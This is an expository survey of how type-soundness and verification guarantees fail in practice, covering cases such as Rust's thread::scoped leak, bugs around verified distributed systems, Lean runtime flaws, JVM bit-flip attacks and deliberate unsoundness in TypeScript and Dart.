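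### Cleanup code that never runs

A Rust library may use "unsafe" blocks if its author makes sure that safe code that calls the library can't cause a memory error. In spring 2015, Rust's standard library turned out to break this rule.

The function `thread::scoped` started a thread that could use its parent's local variables. It returned a guard whose destructor waited for the thread to finish. A destructor is cleanup code that Rust normally runs when a value goes out of scope. The type checker ensured that the guard could not outlive the variables, so the thread had to finish before the variables disappeared, provided that the destructor ran.

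A safe program can prevent a destructor from running. Rust's `Rc` pointer counts its own copies and destroys its contents when the last copy goes away. If the contents include a copy of the pointer, the count never reaches zero. Beingessner (2015), in *Pre-Pooping Your Pants With Rust*, turned this trick into a function called `safe_forget`, which contains no unsafe code, and applied it to the guard. A slightly simplified version:

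```
let mut v = Ok(4);
if let Ok(ref n) = v {
    let guard = thread::scoped(move || println!("{}", n));
    safe_forget(guard);      // the parent no longer waits for the thread
}
v = Err("foo");              // overwrites data the thread may be reading
```

This is a data race, in which one thread changes data while another uses it without coordination. Safe Rust is supposed to make data races impossible.

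The fault lay in the library, which relied on every destructor running even though Rust had never guaranteed this, and not in Rust's typing rules. Programmers had good reason to think it was guaranteed, since `mem::forget`, the standard function for discarding a value without running its destructor, was marked unsafe. The failure still resembles a feature interaction, because it required reference counting, the ability to change shared data, and `Rc` accepting short-lived data. Beingessner listed all three and noted that removing any one of them would have closed the hole.

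Three weeks before Rust 1.0, Rust's developers considered a marker for types that a program must not leak, but every generic container would have had to handle it. They chose instead to make `mem::forget` safe and to state that destructors are not guaranteed to run, so library authors cannot rely on them for memory safety. They also removed `thread::scoped`. Its successor, `thread::scope`, runs the parent's code inside a function that waits for the threads to finish before it returns, so there is no guard for a program to leak.

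Other libraries had also assumed that destructors always run. Beingessner had planned an operation that removes a range of elements from a list and cleans up in a destructor. If a program skipped the destructor, the list would still point to freed memory. One extra line fixed this by shortening the list before removing any elements, so that skipping the destructor loses some elements but exposes no freed memory.

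### What a library author has to prove

Proofs by progress and preservation go through a fixed set of typing rules. Jung, Jourdan and colleagues (2018), in *RustBelt*, call this a closed-world method and argue that it cannot work for Rust, because anyone can write a library with unsafe code, and each such library in effect adds new rules. They therefore defined the meaning of each type independently of the rules.

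For each type, RustBelt specifies what must be true of memory, and of a thread's rights to use it, when the thread owns a value of that type. A second condition covers shared references to such a value. A function has a given type if, whenever its arguments meet the conditions for their types, it runs safely and its result meets the condition for the result type. The function's implementation doesn't otherwise matter, so a library with unsafe code is acceptable if every function it exports has its declared type in this sense. Milner's 1978 proof also worked with the meaning of types, but most researchers abandoned that approach when Wright and Felleisen offered a simpler one.

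Jung and colleagues proved two general theorems about λRust, a formal language that captures the core of Rust. The first is that every ordinary typing rule is correct when types have these meanings. The second is that a program that has a type in this sense never gets stuck, which rules out data races and illegal memory accesses. Together, the theorems show that a program is safe if all its unsafe code is in libraries that meet the condition. A new library needs its own proof, but nobody has to recheck the old proofs. For features added as libraries, this solves the problem that the designers of Java's wildcards failed to solve.

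The researchers checked everything in Rocq and proved the condition for λRust versions of several standard libraries. One was `Mutex`, a lock that gives one thread at a time access to some data. Locking it returns a guard whose destructor unlocks it. The proof explicitly allows for a program that leaks the guard, a possibility the designers of `thread::scoped` overlooked.

The work also uncovered a real bug, which *How MutexGuard was Sync When It Should Not Have Been* (2017) describes. Unless a library's author overrides it, Rust works out from a type's parts whether threads may share values of that type. For the guard of a `Mutex`, Rust required only that the contents were safe to move between threads. But threads that share a guard can all reach the contents, so Rust should have required that the contents were safe to share. A `Cell<i32>`, a number that a program can change through a shared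 reference, is safe to move but not to share. Two threads could therefore use the same number at once, with no unsafe code in the program. One more line in the library would have prevented this. Reviewers had missed the bug because no existing line was incorrect, and a proof of every line in the file would have missed it too.

RustBelt's 2018 model left out parts of real Rust. Real Rust libraries use fast memory operations that give only weak guarantees about the order in which other threads see changes, and the model replaced these with slower operations that give strong guarantees. It also omitted the way Rust unwinds a program after an error. The proofs covered versions of the libraries that the researchers had rewritten in λRust, including `Arc`, a counted pointer that threads can share. Later that year, two members of the project found that one of `Arc`'s functions synchronised too little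 and allowed a data race, as reported in *The Tale of a Bug in Arc* (2018). The earlier proof was correct, but only for a simpler memory than the one real programs use.

### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

Proofs that whole programs are correct have boundaries too. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three programs with such proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each program keeps copies of data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof that the copies stay consistent in a precise sense. They read the code and specifications and checked for bugs known from other systems. They also built a tool that duplicates and reorders network messages and makes disk operations fail. They found 16 bugs.

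| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the operating system | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash could lose data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success if the prover crashed |
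| Protocols for keeping copies consistent | 0 | |

Nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang. One of these also let a client hide extra commands inside an ordinary request, because the shim used line breaks to separate commands and didn't check for line breaks in the client's data. The buggy components typically had only a few hundred lines each, a tiny part of the trusted base.

Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the specification bug in IronFleet by changing seven lines to disable the code that ignores duplicate requests. The altered system still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant their specification to cover duplicates, and added a comment saying so. Whether or not this counts as a bug, a programmer who expected the usual behaviour could have relied on a guarantee that did not exist.

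One bug in the shim row doesn't quite belong there, because it was in code that Rocq had generated from a verified function in Verdi. The function computed the right answer, but it called itself once for every missing log entry, and each call used stack memory, which the proof did not take into account. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leader ran out of stack and crashed.

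For comparison, the researchers examined a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems. They counted 555 confirmed bugs that affected correctness, 12 of them in the protocols. They warn against comparing totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. The three verified research prototypes are also a small sample. Even so, all four unverified systems had protocol bugs, and eight months of searching found none in the verified systems. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs.

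### Beneath the proved code

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a 2026 test in which the AI model Claude searched for vulnerabilities in lean-zip, a compression library. Ten AI agents had written the library in Lean and proved it correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. The tester first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified. Claude relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory error in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

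The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. The sum has to fit into 64 bits, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and copies in as much of the file as it can read. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size field triggers this. The bug was in every version of Lean up to that point, so anyone who relied on a proof about a running Lean program had been trusting this code.

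The second bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, for which the agents had proved no theorems. That code reserves however much memory the file specifies, so a small malicious file can make the program run out of memory and crash. The theorem about compressing and decompressing could not have ruled this out, because it covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, and an attacker can create a file without using lean-zip.

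The fuzzing result supports type soundness more than it supports lean-zip's theorems. Fuzzing is good at finding crashes and memory errors, but Lean's type system rules out most memory errors in ordinary Lean code whether or not anyone proves theorems about it. Claude, which did not know about the theorems, also credited Lean's type system.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes a Lean bug with the same structure as the class-loader bug. Lean has two versions of the function that extracts part of a string. Proofs in Lean use a logical definition, while compiled programs run faster native code. If a program asked for one byte at an extremely large position, the definition gave the empty string but the native code returned the whole string.

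Normally this would affect only running programs. But Lean has a proof method, `native_decide`, that runs compiled code and accepts the result as an axiom. Trail of Bits used ordinary evaluation to prove that a certain piece of text was empty and `native_decide` to prove that it was not. From that contradiction they derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, unlike in the July 2026 bug, and Lean's list of the axioms behind the proof showed the extra one. Lean's developers fixed the memory error within about three hours and the disagreement between the versions within five days. (Proofs about neural networks face a similar mismatch, between exact arithmetic and the rounded arithmetic of real chips.)

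### A flipped bit and a lamp

Even with a correct runtime and compiler, the hardware may not do what it should. Govindavajhala and Appel (2003), in *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*, point out that every soundness proof for Java assumes that the computer carries out its instructions faithfully. They wrote a Java program that passes all the checks and then waits for a memory error. With shortened classes, it works like this:

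```
class A { A a1;  B b;   int i; }
class B { A a1;  A a2;  A a3;  }
```

The program creates one object of class `A` and fills the rest of memory with objects of class `B`. Every field of type `A` points to the single `A` object. Suppose a cosmic ray flips one bit in one of these pointers. The altered pointer probably points to a `B` object, but the program still treats it as a pointer to an `A`. When the program reads field `b` through it, the machine fetches the second field of a `B` object, `a2`, which points to the `A` object. The program now has a variable `q` of type `B` and a variable `p` of type `A` that both point to the same object.

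```
void write(int address, int value) {
    p.i = address - offset;    // stores a number in the third field
    q.a3.i = value;            // uses the same field as a pointer
}
```

Here `offset` is the distance from the start of an `A` object to its field `i`. The method passes the type checker and can write any value to any address, which is enough to take over the JVM.

With IBM's JVM, about 70% of single-bit errors in the program's own memory were exploitable. The researchers also flipped random bits anywhere in the machine's memory, and 998 of 3,032 trials ended in a takeover. Finally, they opened a PC and heated its memory chips to about 100 °C with a 50-watt spotlight bulb. In about 15 trials against IBM's JVM, the attack succeeded at roughly the 71% rate they had predicted.

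An attacker with no access to the machine would have had to wait months for a natural error. Later chips made the attack much easier. Project Zero, a Google security research team (not the Rust plan of the same name), showed that software can flip bits on many memory chips from 2010 onwards by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory, an effect called Rowhammer. Error-correcting memory needs 12.5% more bits and defends effectively against isolated errors, though Govindavajhala and Appel caution that the protection is not complete.

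### Why the proved parts held up

Each of these guarantees has the form "if the loader, the libraries, the runtime and the hardware behave as the model assumes, then the forbidden outcome never happens". In each case, one assumption was false. Usually nobody had tested it, and sometimes nobody had noticed it was an assumption.

The proved parts did much better, and Fonseca and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. A single mistake is enough to leave a bug in unverified code, but a bug in verified code survives only if the specification or the verifier also contains a mistake that hides it.

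Proving code correct makes bugs in it rarer, but does not protect it from bugs elsewhere. Verified functions share memory with the runtime, so once an attacker can overwrite that memory, the theorems about those functions no longer describe what the machine does. Testers can still use the proof to decide where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only the code surrounding the verified code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses Verdi's stack overflow because none of its tests measure how much memory the verified code uses.

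## Why do designers accept unsoundness on purpose?

The holes described so far in ML, Java and Rust were accidental. But designers also leave some holes in a language knowingly, because closing them would sacrifice too much convenience, speed or compatibility.

Four well-known compromises, in Java, Eiffel, TypeScript and Dart, involve covariance, a rule under which the type of a container varies in the same direction as the type of its contents. Proper Treatment's *Why not covariant generics?* (2011) gives the example of treating a bowl of apples as a bowl of fruit. This is fine if people only eat from the bowl. But someone who thinks of it as a fruit bowl may add a banana, and then a person who expects an apple gets a banana.

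### Java checks every write

Java's arrays are covariant. String is a subtype of Object, so an array of strings counts as an array of objects, and this program compiles:

```
Object[] items = new String[1];   // accepted: String[] is a subtype of Object[]
items[0] = 42;                    // accepted: 42 is an Object
```

When it runs, the second line fails with an ArrayStoreException.

Before Java had generics, covariance let a programmer write one method that took an `Object[]` and could sort or copy an array of any class. To make this safe, every array stores its element type, and the JVM checks new elements against it.

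The check prevents a write that would break preservation by leaving an integer in an array of strings. The program throws an ArrayStoreException instead, and the theorem still holds because its list of permitted errors includes that exception, along with division by zero and failed casts. *Type Unsoundness in Practice* (Mezzetti, Møller and Strocco, 2016) describes array-store and cast checks as run-time checks that complement parts of a static type system.

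### Eiffel's truck drivers

Bertrand Meyer's language Eiffel lets a subclass narrow the argument types of a method it inherits. In an example adapted from earthli's *Static-typing for languages with covariant parameters*, any driver can drive a vehicle, but the subclass TRUCK redefines `drive` to require a truck driver.

```
v: VEHICLE;  t: TRUCK;  d: DRIVER
create t;  create d
v := t           -- accepted: every truck is a vehicle
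v.drive (d)      -- accepted: any driver can drive a vehicle
```

The last line calls the truck's version of `drive`, which may use a property that only truck drivers have. Eiffel programmers call this a catcall.

Under the safe rule, a redefined method must instead accept at least everything the original accepted. Cook (1989), in *A proposal for making Eiffel type-safe*, wanted inheritance to respect subtyping, but conceded that this rule makes redefining argument types almost useless, since programmers rarely want a method to accept more than before. According to *Solving covariance problems with match-bounded polymorphism*, an important part of his solution was to replace covariant arguments with bounded type parameters. In the example, VEHICLE would take its driver's type as a parameter, so the checker could determine which drivers a given vehicle accepts.

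Meyer found Cook's corrections too restrictive. In July 1989 his company, Interactive Software Engineering (1989), posted a long defence of the existing rules, describing one critic's repair as "rather baroque".

Meyer later proposed banning the dangerous calls. One objection was that a procedure could be legal until somebody wrote the first subclass of a class it used, and would then have to be rewritten. *Type safe Eiffel (3, chapter "Covariance" included)* points out that catcalls require both covariant arguments and the ability to treat a truck as a vehicle, so forbidding either would prevent them. The designer knew about this interaction and kept both features.

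Eiffel's standards committee worked on repairs too, but *Petition for examples of covariance* says that none had been fully implemented and analysed. The petition claims that Eiffel never needed covariant arguments, and it asks readers for examples where they are necessary because people were still reluctant to give them up. By then compatibility was also an obstacle, since *Type safe Eiffel* admits that a compiler that rules out run-time type errors has to reject some programs that the existing compiler accepts.

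### TypeScript's non-goal

TypeScript adds types to JavaScript. Microsoft's list of design goals for TypeScript includes a section of non-goals, and one of them is a sound or "provably correct" type system. The language is supposed to balance correctness against productivity instead. The following program compiles:

```
const prices: number[] = [5];
const cells: (number | string)[] = prices;     // accepted: arrays are covariant
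cells.push("10");                              // accepted: cells may hold text
const total: number = prices[0] + prices[1];
console.log(total);                            // prints 510
```

In JavaScript, adding a number to text joins them, so `total` has type number but holds the text "510". The Java program stopped at the corresponding write, but this one prints a wrong sum and keeps running.

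TypeScript could not copy Java's solution without giving up other goals. Its compiler removes all types and produces plain JavaScript with no run-time overhead, so the running program has no record of element types to check against. The remaining option is to reject the program, but the compiler would then also reject a lot of harmless JavaScript. moonythm's *Explaining TS's handling of array variance checking* predicts that TypeScript will probably never close this hole, because so much existing code relies on it.

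TypeScript's *Type compatibility* gives a similar reason for an unsound rule for function types. The rule lets a program register a handler for all input events even if the handler only works for mouse events. According to the documentation, such errors are rare and the pattern is common in JavaScript. Programmers can make the compiler report such code by turning on `strictFunctionTypes`.

In *Understanding TypeScript*, Bierman, Abadi and Torgersen split a core of the language into a safe part, which they proved sound, and an extra layer of unsafe rules. They argue that some unsound languages are worse than others. In classical logic any two inconsistent theories are equivalent, but a programming language with one unsound rule can still catch most mistakes. A designer can therefore give up some soundness for other goals in TypeScript, but not in the kernel of a proof assistant. Bierman and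 his colleagues concede that TypeScript's types may not be good enough for security or for performance optimisations, which need precise guarantees.

### Dart tries both

Google announced Dart in 2011 with optional types that were unsound by design. Production mode ignored type annotations at run time. Checked mode, meant for development, tested them at each assignment but still missed some errors. The designers did not want types to get in a programmer's way, and the language specification said that sound rules for generics "fly in the face of programmer intuition".

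Mezzetti and colleagues tested whether Dart's unsoundness was worth having. They identified ten sources of it and modified the type checker so that each could be removed separately. They then ran the checker on 1,883 projects from Dart's public package repository, totaling 2.4 million lines, and counted the new warnings. The table shows how many projects received more than five new warnings. "Dynamic" is the type Dart gives to anything without an annotation.

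| Hole closed | Projects with more than five new warnings |
|---|---|
| Calling any method on a dynamic value | 75.3% |
| Using a dynamic value where the program declares a simple type | 69.8% |
| Dynamic contents in lists and other generic types | 52.1% |
| Dynamic parts in function types | 10.1% |
| Function types and redefined methods that may vary in either direction (four holes together) | 2.8% |

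The other two holes, one of which was covariant generics, affected 9% and 18% of projects.

They then examined 51 of the new warnings by hand and judged that 20 were artefacts of the type system. The other 31 pointed to mistakes a programmer would probably want to fix, usually by changing a few annotations. Most of the 20 artefacts came from the design of the standard library or from Dart's lack of generic methods, and none came from a programmer using the unsoundness to do something clever. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small and their judgements are subjective, but the results give little support to the idea that programmers needed all the freedom that unsoundness gave them.

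Stricter rules could also make working programs fail, because checked mode uses the same rules at run time. The researchers ran 1,032 test files that had passed before. Closing the four holes in the last row affected 1.8% of them, always because of quirks in Dart's virtual machine, but closing the hole in generics affected 81.3%.

All ten repairs to Dart together took 121 lines in the type checker and 42 in the virtual machine, even though a sound type system was supposed to be very hard on its implementers too. These counts somewhat understate the work, since a sound Dart that was pleasant to use would also need generic methods and better type inference, which are much larger tasks.

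### What the change cost

Google's engineers were already building such a system, called strong mode. Menon lists millions of lines of existing code among the project's challenges in *Dart*, a set of slides. Users wanted stricter checking more than the team had expected, and had few objections to changing their code. In June 2017 the developers decided to make strong mode first optional, then the default and finally the only mode, according to Dart (2017). Android Police's *Dart, Google's home-grown programming language, reaches version 2.0* (2018) reported that version 2.0 came out in August 2018 after two years of development.

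Dart's generics are still covariant. A program may treat an object that writes integers as one that writes anything, and then give it text. The compiler accepts this, but a run-time check stops the program, according to Dart's proposal for more precise generics. Dart became sound partly by adopting the kind of run-time check that Java uses for arrays.

Dart took longer to make its handling of null sound. In Dart 2.0, a variable of type String could still hold null, and fixing this required another migration. Dart's developers let old and new code run together for years, but the documentation warned that such mixed programs could still hit null errors, so a program got the full guarantee only after every library it used had migrated. The migration even needed an extra kind of type that existed only during the transition, according to the abstract of a 2024 keynote at the ‹Programming› conference.

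In return, the compiler could rely on the types. Dart's developers give the example of a method that reads an animal's age. In Dart 1, a type annotation could be wrong, so the compiled code had to check what sort of object it had received, which took 26 machine instructions even after optimisation. Dart 2 needed 10, and the version with sound null checking needs 3.

### When checks are expensive

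Soundness made Dart programs faster, but it can make programs far slower when only part of the code has types. This is typical in gradual typing, where programmers add type annotations to old code a piece at a time. To keep the typed parts sound, the language checks values that arrive from untyped parts. Checking a number is quick, but a function has to be wrapped in code that checks every later call.

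In *Is Sound Gradual Typing Dead?* (2016), Takikawa, Feltey and colleagues measured this slowdown in Typed Racket, then the oldest implementation of sound gradual typing. They wrote a typed and an untyped version of every module in twelve programs, then timed every possible mixture 30 times. A program with n modules has 2ⁿ mixtures, so the largest program, with 16 modules, had 65,536.

In four of the twelve programs, the slowest mixture took more than 100 times as long as the untyped program. One of the four, a text-searching library with six modules, ran about 30% faster with types everywhere than with none, but a team adding those types gradually could get stuck. Typing one particular module made the library 88 times slower, and typing a second could make it 104 times slower. Typing three more barely helped, and performance recovered only when the last module was typed. Three of the twelve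 programs never ran more than three times slower in any mixture, so the slowdown depends heavily on where the boundary between typed and untyped code falls. The researchers concluded that, with the technology of the time, sound gradual typing was dead.

The following year, Bolz-Tereick, Siek and Tobin-Hochstadt reported in *Sound gradual typing only mostly dead* that an experimental compiler, which optimises programs while they run, greatly reduced the overhead on benchmarks from the same study. Another design from 2017 gave up a little flexibility to keep its checks simple, and had minimal overhead even on benchmarks chosen to be difficult. The slowdowns therefore came largely from one implementation, a possibility Takikawa and colleagues had acknowledged.

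*Safe & Efficient Gradual Typing for TypeScript* (Rastogi, Swamy and colleagues, 2014) describes a sound compiler mode for TypeScript that uses stricter rules and run-time checks. According to results cited by Takikawa and colleagues, fully typed programs ran only 6.5% slower on average in this mode, but programs without annotations ran 22 times slower. Most TypeScript programs use some untyped JavaScript, so the designers' preference for no run-time checks is understandable.

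### "Soundy" analysis

*In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues, 2015) defends deliberate unsoundness in static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, for example to find bugs. An analysis is sound if its result covers everything the program could do. Livshits and colleagues knew of no realistic tool for whole programs that met this standard. Features such as JavaScript's `eval`, which runs text as code, could do almost anything, so a tool that allowed for every possibility would produce too many false alarms or run too slowly to be usable. Practical tools therefore often assume that `eval` does nothing unless they can work out what the text will be.

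"In Defense of Soundiness" calls an analysis "soundy" if it handles most features soundly and makes specific, well-identified exceptions for the rest. Users of bug finders and code editors can tolerate this, because a tool that finds most bugs is still useful. The argument is convincing for such tools, but it doesn't apply to a compiler that removes run-time checks because it trusts the types, or to anyone who relies on a guarantee against an attacker.

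"In Defense of Soundiness" criticises its own field for hiding exceptions in asides, and argues that calling an analysis sound apart from `eval` doesn't help if nearly every large JavaScript program uses `eval`. Researchers should measure how much of real programs' behaviour each exception excludes. Smaragdakis, one of the paper's ten authors, has since explored an analysis that is fully sound but gives results for only part of a program. That seems the better choice wherever somebody will act on the result without checking it.

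### Exceptions people forget

Disclosing unsoundness works only if users remember it. Google never hid Dart's unsoundness, yet Menon reports in his slides that programmers thought the type system was sound. They were confused when a list declared to contain numbers turned out to contain text, and when declaring a type did not make their programs faster. Menon gives no figures, but he worked on Dart at Google and was describing the users of his own team's language.

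Later features also come to depend on old holes. When Dart gained asynchronous functions, which return a placeholder for a result that will arrive later, the type checker allowed them to return null only because generics were covariant. Even `List<int> x = [1, 2, 3]` relied on a hole, since Dart gave the list on the right a dynamic element type. Closing either hole would have meant changing the newer feature or its typing rules too, which helps explain why the repair to generics affected 81.3% of the tests.

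A guarded exception can also constrain later features. Java's array check needs each array's element type at run time, but the compiler erases type parameters, so Java programs cannot create an array whose elements have type `List<String>`.

Deliberate holes can also make accidental ones harder to notice. Bierman and colleagues found several mistakes in TypeScript's specification and compiler while writing down its rules precisely. The mistakes were minor, but a user who ran into one had no easy way to tell whether the designers had intended it.

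### Changing the theorem instead of the program

Java and TypeScript both disclose an exception to soundness for arrays, but only Java guards it at run time. A Java program stops before it writes an integer into an array of strings, while a TypeScript program continues with a wrong value. A guard is much better if stopping is acceptable, as it is for an accounting program that can report an error, but not for the software that flies an aircraft.

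Designers can also make a soundness theorem true by having it forbid fewer outcomes, without changing what any program does. Axis of Eval's *Why I find Dart's production mode evil* (2012) discusses a Dart 1 program in which a variable of type Pig ends up holding a Cow. Production mode allows the assignment, and the program fails later when it calls `oink`, a method cows don't have. The Dart team considered this safe because the program fails with a defined error. They were right if only memory corruption counts as going wrong, but by that standard Dart 1 would have been sound with no type checker at all.

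The later error may never occur. In an example from Dart's developers, a function takes a list of temporary files and deletes each one. Dart 1 accepted a list that also contained a bank account. Bank accounts also had a `delete` method, so the program deleted the account without any error.

Mezzetti and colleagues show that the number of holes that must be closed depends on which outcomes the guarantee forbids. Dart's designers would have to close all ten to rule out both calls to missing methods and values that don't match a variable's declared type, but only five to rule out just the calls to missing methods. The bank account has a `delete` method, so deleting it would not violate this weaker guarantee.

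## How often are soundness proofs and type checkers wrong?

Most of the failures described so far are famous, so they are a poor guide to how common failure is. A few researchers have looked more systematically, some by checking published definitions and theorems and others by counting bugs in compilers. The difference matters because an error in the theory affects every compiler that follows it, while a programmer's mistake affects only one.

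### Nine papers put to the test

Redex is a tool for running the definition of a language. Given a grammar and evaluation rules, it can execute example programs, or generate random ones and test a claim such as progress on each. To find out whether this was worth the effort, Klein, Clements and colleagues (2012), in *Run Your Research*, took nine papers from the 2009 International Conference on Functional Programming, wrote each paper's formal system in Redex and turned its claims into tests.

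Klein and colleagues found mistakes in all nine papers, and the papers' authors confirmed them. Many were slips, such as a rule with the wrong variable, but five papers contained a theorem that was false as written. Klein and colleagues could fix the problems in three of these five, but they could not find and verify a fix for the other two in a modest amount of time.

One of the false theorems was about memoisation, which stores the results of function calls for reuse. The theorem was that any step a program takes with memoisation corresponds to something it could do without memoisation. Random testing quickly produced a counterexample in which the table of stored results already contained a wrong entry. A run that starts with an empty table probably never reaches that state, so the technique itself seems fine. But a proof by induction over steps needs a claim about every intermediate state,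 and the paper had no condition ruling out bad tables. In another paper, a lemma failed for any program containing a constant, because a translation had no case for constants.

None of the mistakes destroyed a paper's main contribution. Five in nine is not an error rate for soundness proofs, because Klein and colleagues chose papers that looked suitable for Redex, all from one year of one conference, and most of the theorems were about program transformations or analyses rather than type soundness. The nine papers may also contain further errors that random testing missed. Still, the study shows that false theorems got past the reviewers of a leading conference and could be caught with little effort. Klein and colleagues estimate that modelling and testing a paper took less time than understanding it.

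### WebAssembly's official definition

WebAssembly is a low-level language that all major browsers run. Any website can send WebAssembly code to a visitor's machine, so the browser has to type-check the code before running it. WebAssembly has an official formal definition, which is unusual for a language from industry. The working group stated in its 2017 paper and draft specification that the type system was sound, but nobody had published a proof.

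Watt (2018), in *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification*, wrote the definition in the proof assistant Isabelle and set out to prove the claim. The attempt exposed several errors, and some of them made the type system unsound:

- When a program divides by zero or reads outside its memory, it produces a "trap", which is supposed to pass up through all the enclosing blocks and end the program. Under the draft's rules, a run could get stuck before the trap reached the top, so progress was false.
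- The typing rule for "return" accepted a return that was not inside any function call. Finding the right repair took a while, and Watt modelled several candidates for the working group.
- WebAssembly programs can call functions that the browser supplies. These may do almost anything as long as they respect certain conditions, such as not changing the type of a constant. The conditions were too weak, so a browser function could respect them all and still make an accepted program crash.

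Watt calls the last of these the "big one" in the slides *Mechanising WebAssembly*. The 2017 paper had not formalised the interface to the browser, so it was an unmodelled extension until Watt added it to the model. The working group rewrote that part of the specification, and Watt then completed the proof for the corrected version. All this happened before WebAssembly 1.0 became an official standard in 2019.

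The errors were in a document, and a browser would have handled traps correctly if its programmers had followed the obvious intention. But the language was small and had a careful formal definition, and its designers had still announced a false soundness theorem.

Watt's model left out the decoding of binary files, the details of arithmetic, and instantiation, the phase that links modules together and sets up their memory. *Two Mechanisations of WebAssembly 1.0* (Watt, Rao and colleagues, 2021) filled most of these gaps, using both Isabelle and Rocq. Instantiation was awkward because its official definition is deliberately circular. The starting values of global variables depend on the state that instantiation produces, and that state depends on the starting values, so an implementation has to find a workable order for computing them. Watt and colleagues proved their Isabelle implementation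 of instantiation equivalent to the official definition, but had not yet done so for the Rocq one.

The theorem had changed too. In the standard, preservation also requires that existing global state never disappears or changes type, even if the program as a whole would stay well typed. The theorem Watt proved in 2018 was true, but it allowed some behaviour that the working group later decided to forbid.

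### Why proofs about small Scalas did not grow

Scala was already in wide use while researchers were still trying to prove that DOT (dependent object types), a model of its core, was sound. *The Essence of Dependent Object Types* dates the start of this work to 2007.

The difficulty comes from objects that have types as members. A programmer can give such a type a lower and an upper bound. If an object `x` has a type member `T` with lower bound String and upper bound Int, then String is a subtype of `x.T` and `x.T` is a subtype of Int, so the checker has to accept a string as an integer. Bounds like these are called bad bounds, and they also cause the null hole in Scala.

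The first version of DOT with a machine-checked soundness proof, µDOT, appeared in 2014. It had objects with type members, a way to refer to those members, and almost nothing else. Rompf and Amin (2016), in *Type Soundness for Dependent Object Types (DOT)*, explain why the proof did not extend. It relied on two properties of subtyping:

Transitivity means that if S is a subtype of T, and T is a subtype of U, then S is a subtype of U. Narrowing means that a subtype relation that holds when x has some type still holds when x has a more specific type.

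A soundness proof needs narrowing, which means that code still type-checks when a variable's type is replaced with a more specific one, because a program may call a function with an argument whose type is more specific than the declared one. Adding any of several ordinary Scala features to µDOT, a small formal model of Scala's type system, breaks at least one of narrowing and transitivity of subtyping. Even adding a type that has no values does this.

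Rejecting every type with bad bounds doesn't work, because narrowing can combine two valid types into a contradictory one. Suppose `x` has a type member `A` with no restrictions. The type `x.A & { type B = Int }` describes objects that belong to `x.A` and also have a member `B` equal to Int, and it passes the check. If the program then supplies an `x` in which `A` is `{ type B = String }`, which also passes, the combined type requires `B` to be both Int and String. This problem ruled out a proof strategy that earlier work on DOT had suggested.

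Rompf and Amin stopped trying to keep contradictory types out of programs. In their version of DOT, a newly created object must give each of its type members an exact value, such as `type T = Int`, rather than just bounds, so no object with bad bounds can exist at run time. Code that assumes such an object may pass the checker, but it never runs because the program can't create the object. The proof therefore needs the troublesome properties only for objects that exist at run time. Rompf and Amin checked the proof in Rocq for a language with recursive, union and intersection types.

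The argument holds only if every variable that appears in a type refers to a real object by the time the code runs. This is not always true in full Scala, where a variable can be null or lazy. A program computes a lazy variable's value only when it first needs it. Scala's designer, Odersky, gives the example `lazy val p: S = p` in *Scaling DOT to Scala* (2016). Evaluating `p` would loop forever, but a program can mention `p` in a type without evaluating it, so it can rely on the type's bounds without ever creating an object that guarantees they are good.

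Rompf and Amin left out null, lazy values, classes, inheritance, assignment and type projections (which select a type member from a type instead of from an object). They expected inheritance and assignment to cause little trouble, but they did not know how to handle type projections and considered Scala's treatment of null incompatible with soundness.

Working on the proof also showed them where to look for holes in the real compiler. Scala 2.11.8 accepted a program like this one, which uses neither null nor lazy values:

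```
trait Loop {
  type Low  >: Any <: High       // above Any, below High
  type High >: Low <: Nothing    // above Low, below Nothing
}
val p = new Loop {}
def convert(x: Any): Nothing = (x: p.High)
val n: Int = convert("text")     // accepted, fails when it runs
```

Every value has type Any, while Nothing has no values and is a subtype of every type. The compiler did check the bounds. For `Low`, it had to establish that Any is a subtype of `High`, which follows if Any is a subtype of `Low` and `Low` is a subtype of `High`. But those are the declarations whose consistency it was checking, so the reasoning is circular. DOT's rule about exact type members excludes the program.

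Odersky described repairs to Scala's next compiler that restricted lazy values and type projections. The repairs broke some clever programming tricks, so a special setting kept the old behaviour available for a time. He also wanted a machine-checked proof for any fundamental departure from DOT, because the theory had turned out to hold "many more surprises" than one might think.

In *A Simple Soundness Proof for Dependent Object Types*, Rapoport, Kabir and colleagues (2017) complained that the existing proofs for DOT were hard to modify because they were complicated and mixed several concerns together, and offered a more modular one. Yet in 2020 Giarrusso, Stefanesco and colleagues, in their slides *Scala Step-by-Step*, still called type soundness "Scala's Open Problem". Their paper of that year lists features of full Scala that the current versions of DOT could not express, including subtyping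 between recursive types, which Rompf and Amin's version had supported but later versions had dropped.

### Bugs that users report

Compilers have public lists of bugs, so they are easier to study in bulk. In *Well-Typed Programs Can Go Wrong*, Chaliasos, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2021) collected 4,153 typing bugs that developers had fixed in the compilers for four JVM languages (Java, Scala, Kotlin and Groovy), then examined a random sample of 80 for each language.

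| What went wrong | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler rejected a correct program | 163 | 50.9% |
| The compiler crashed | 79 | 24.7% |
| The compiled program misbehaved | 53 | 16.6% |
| The error message or warning was misleading | 18 | 5.6% |
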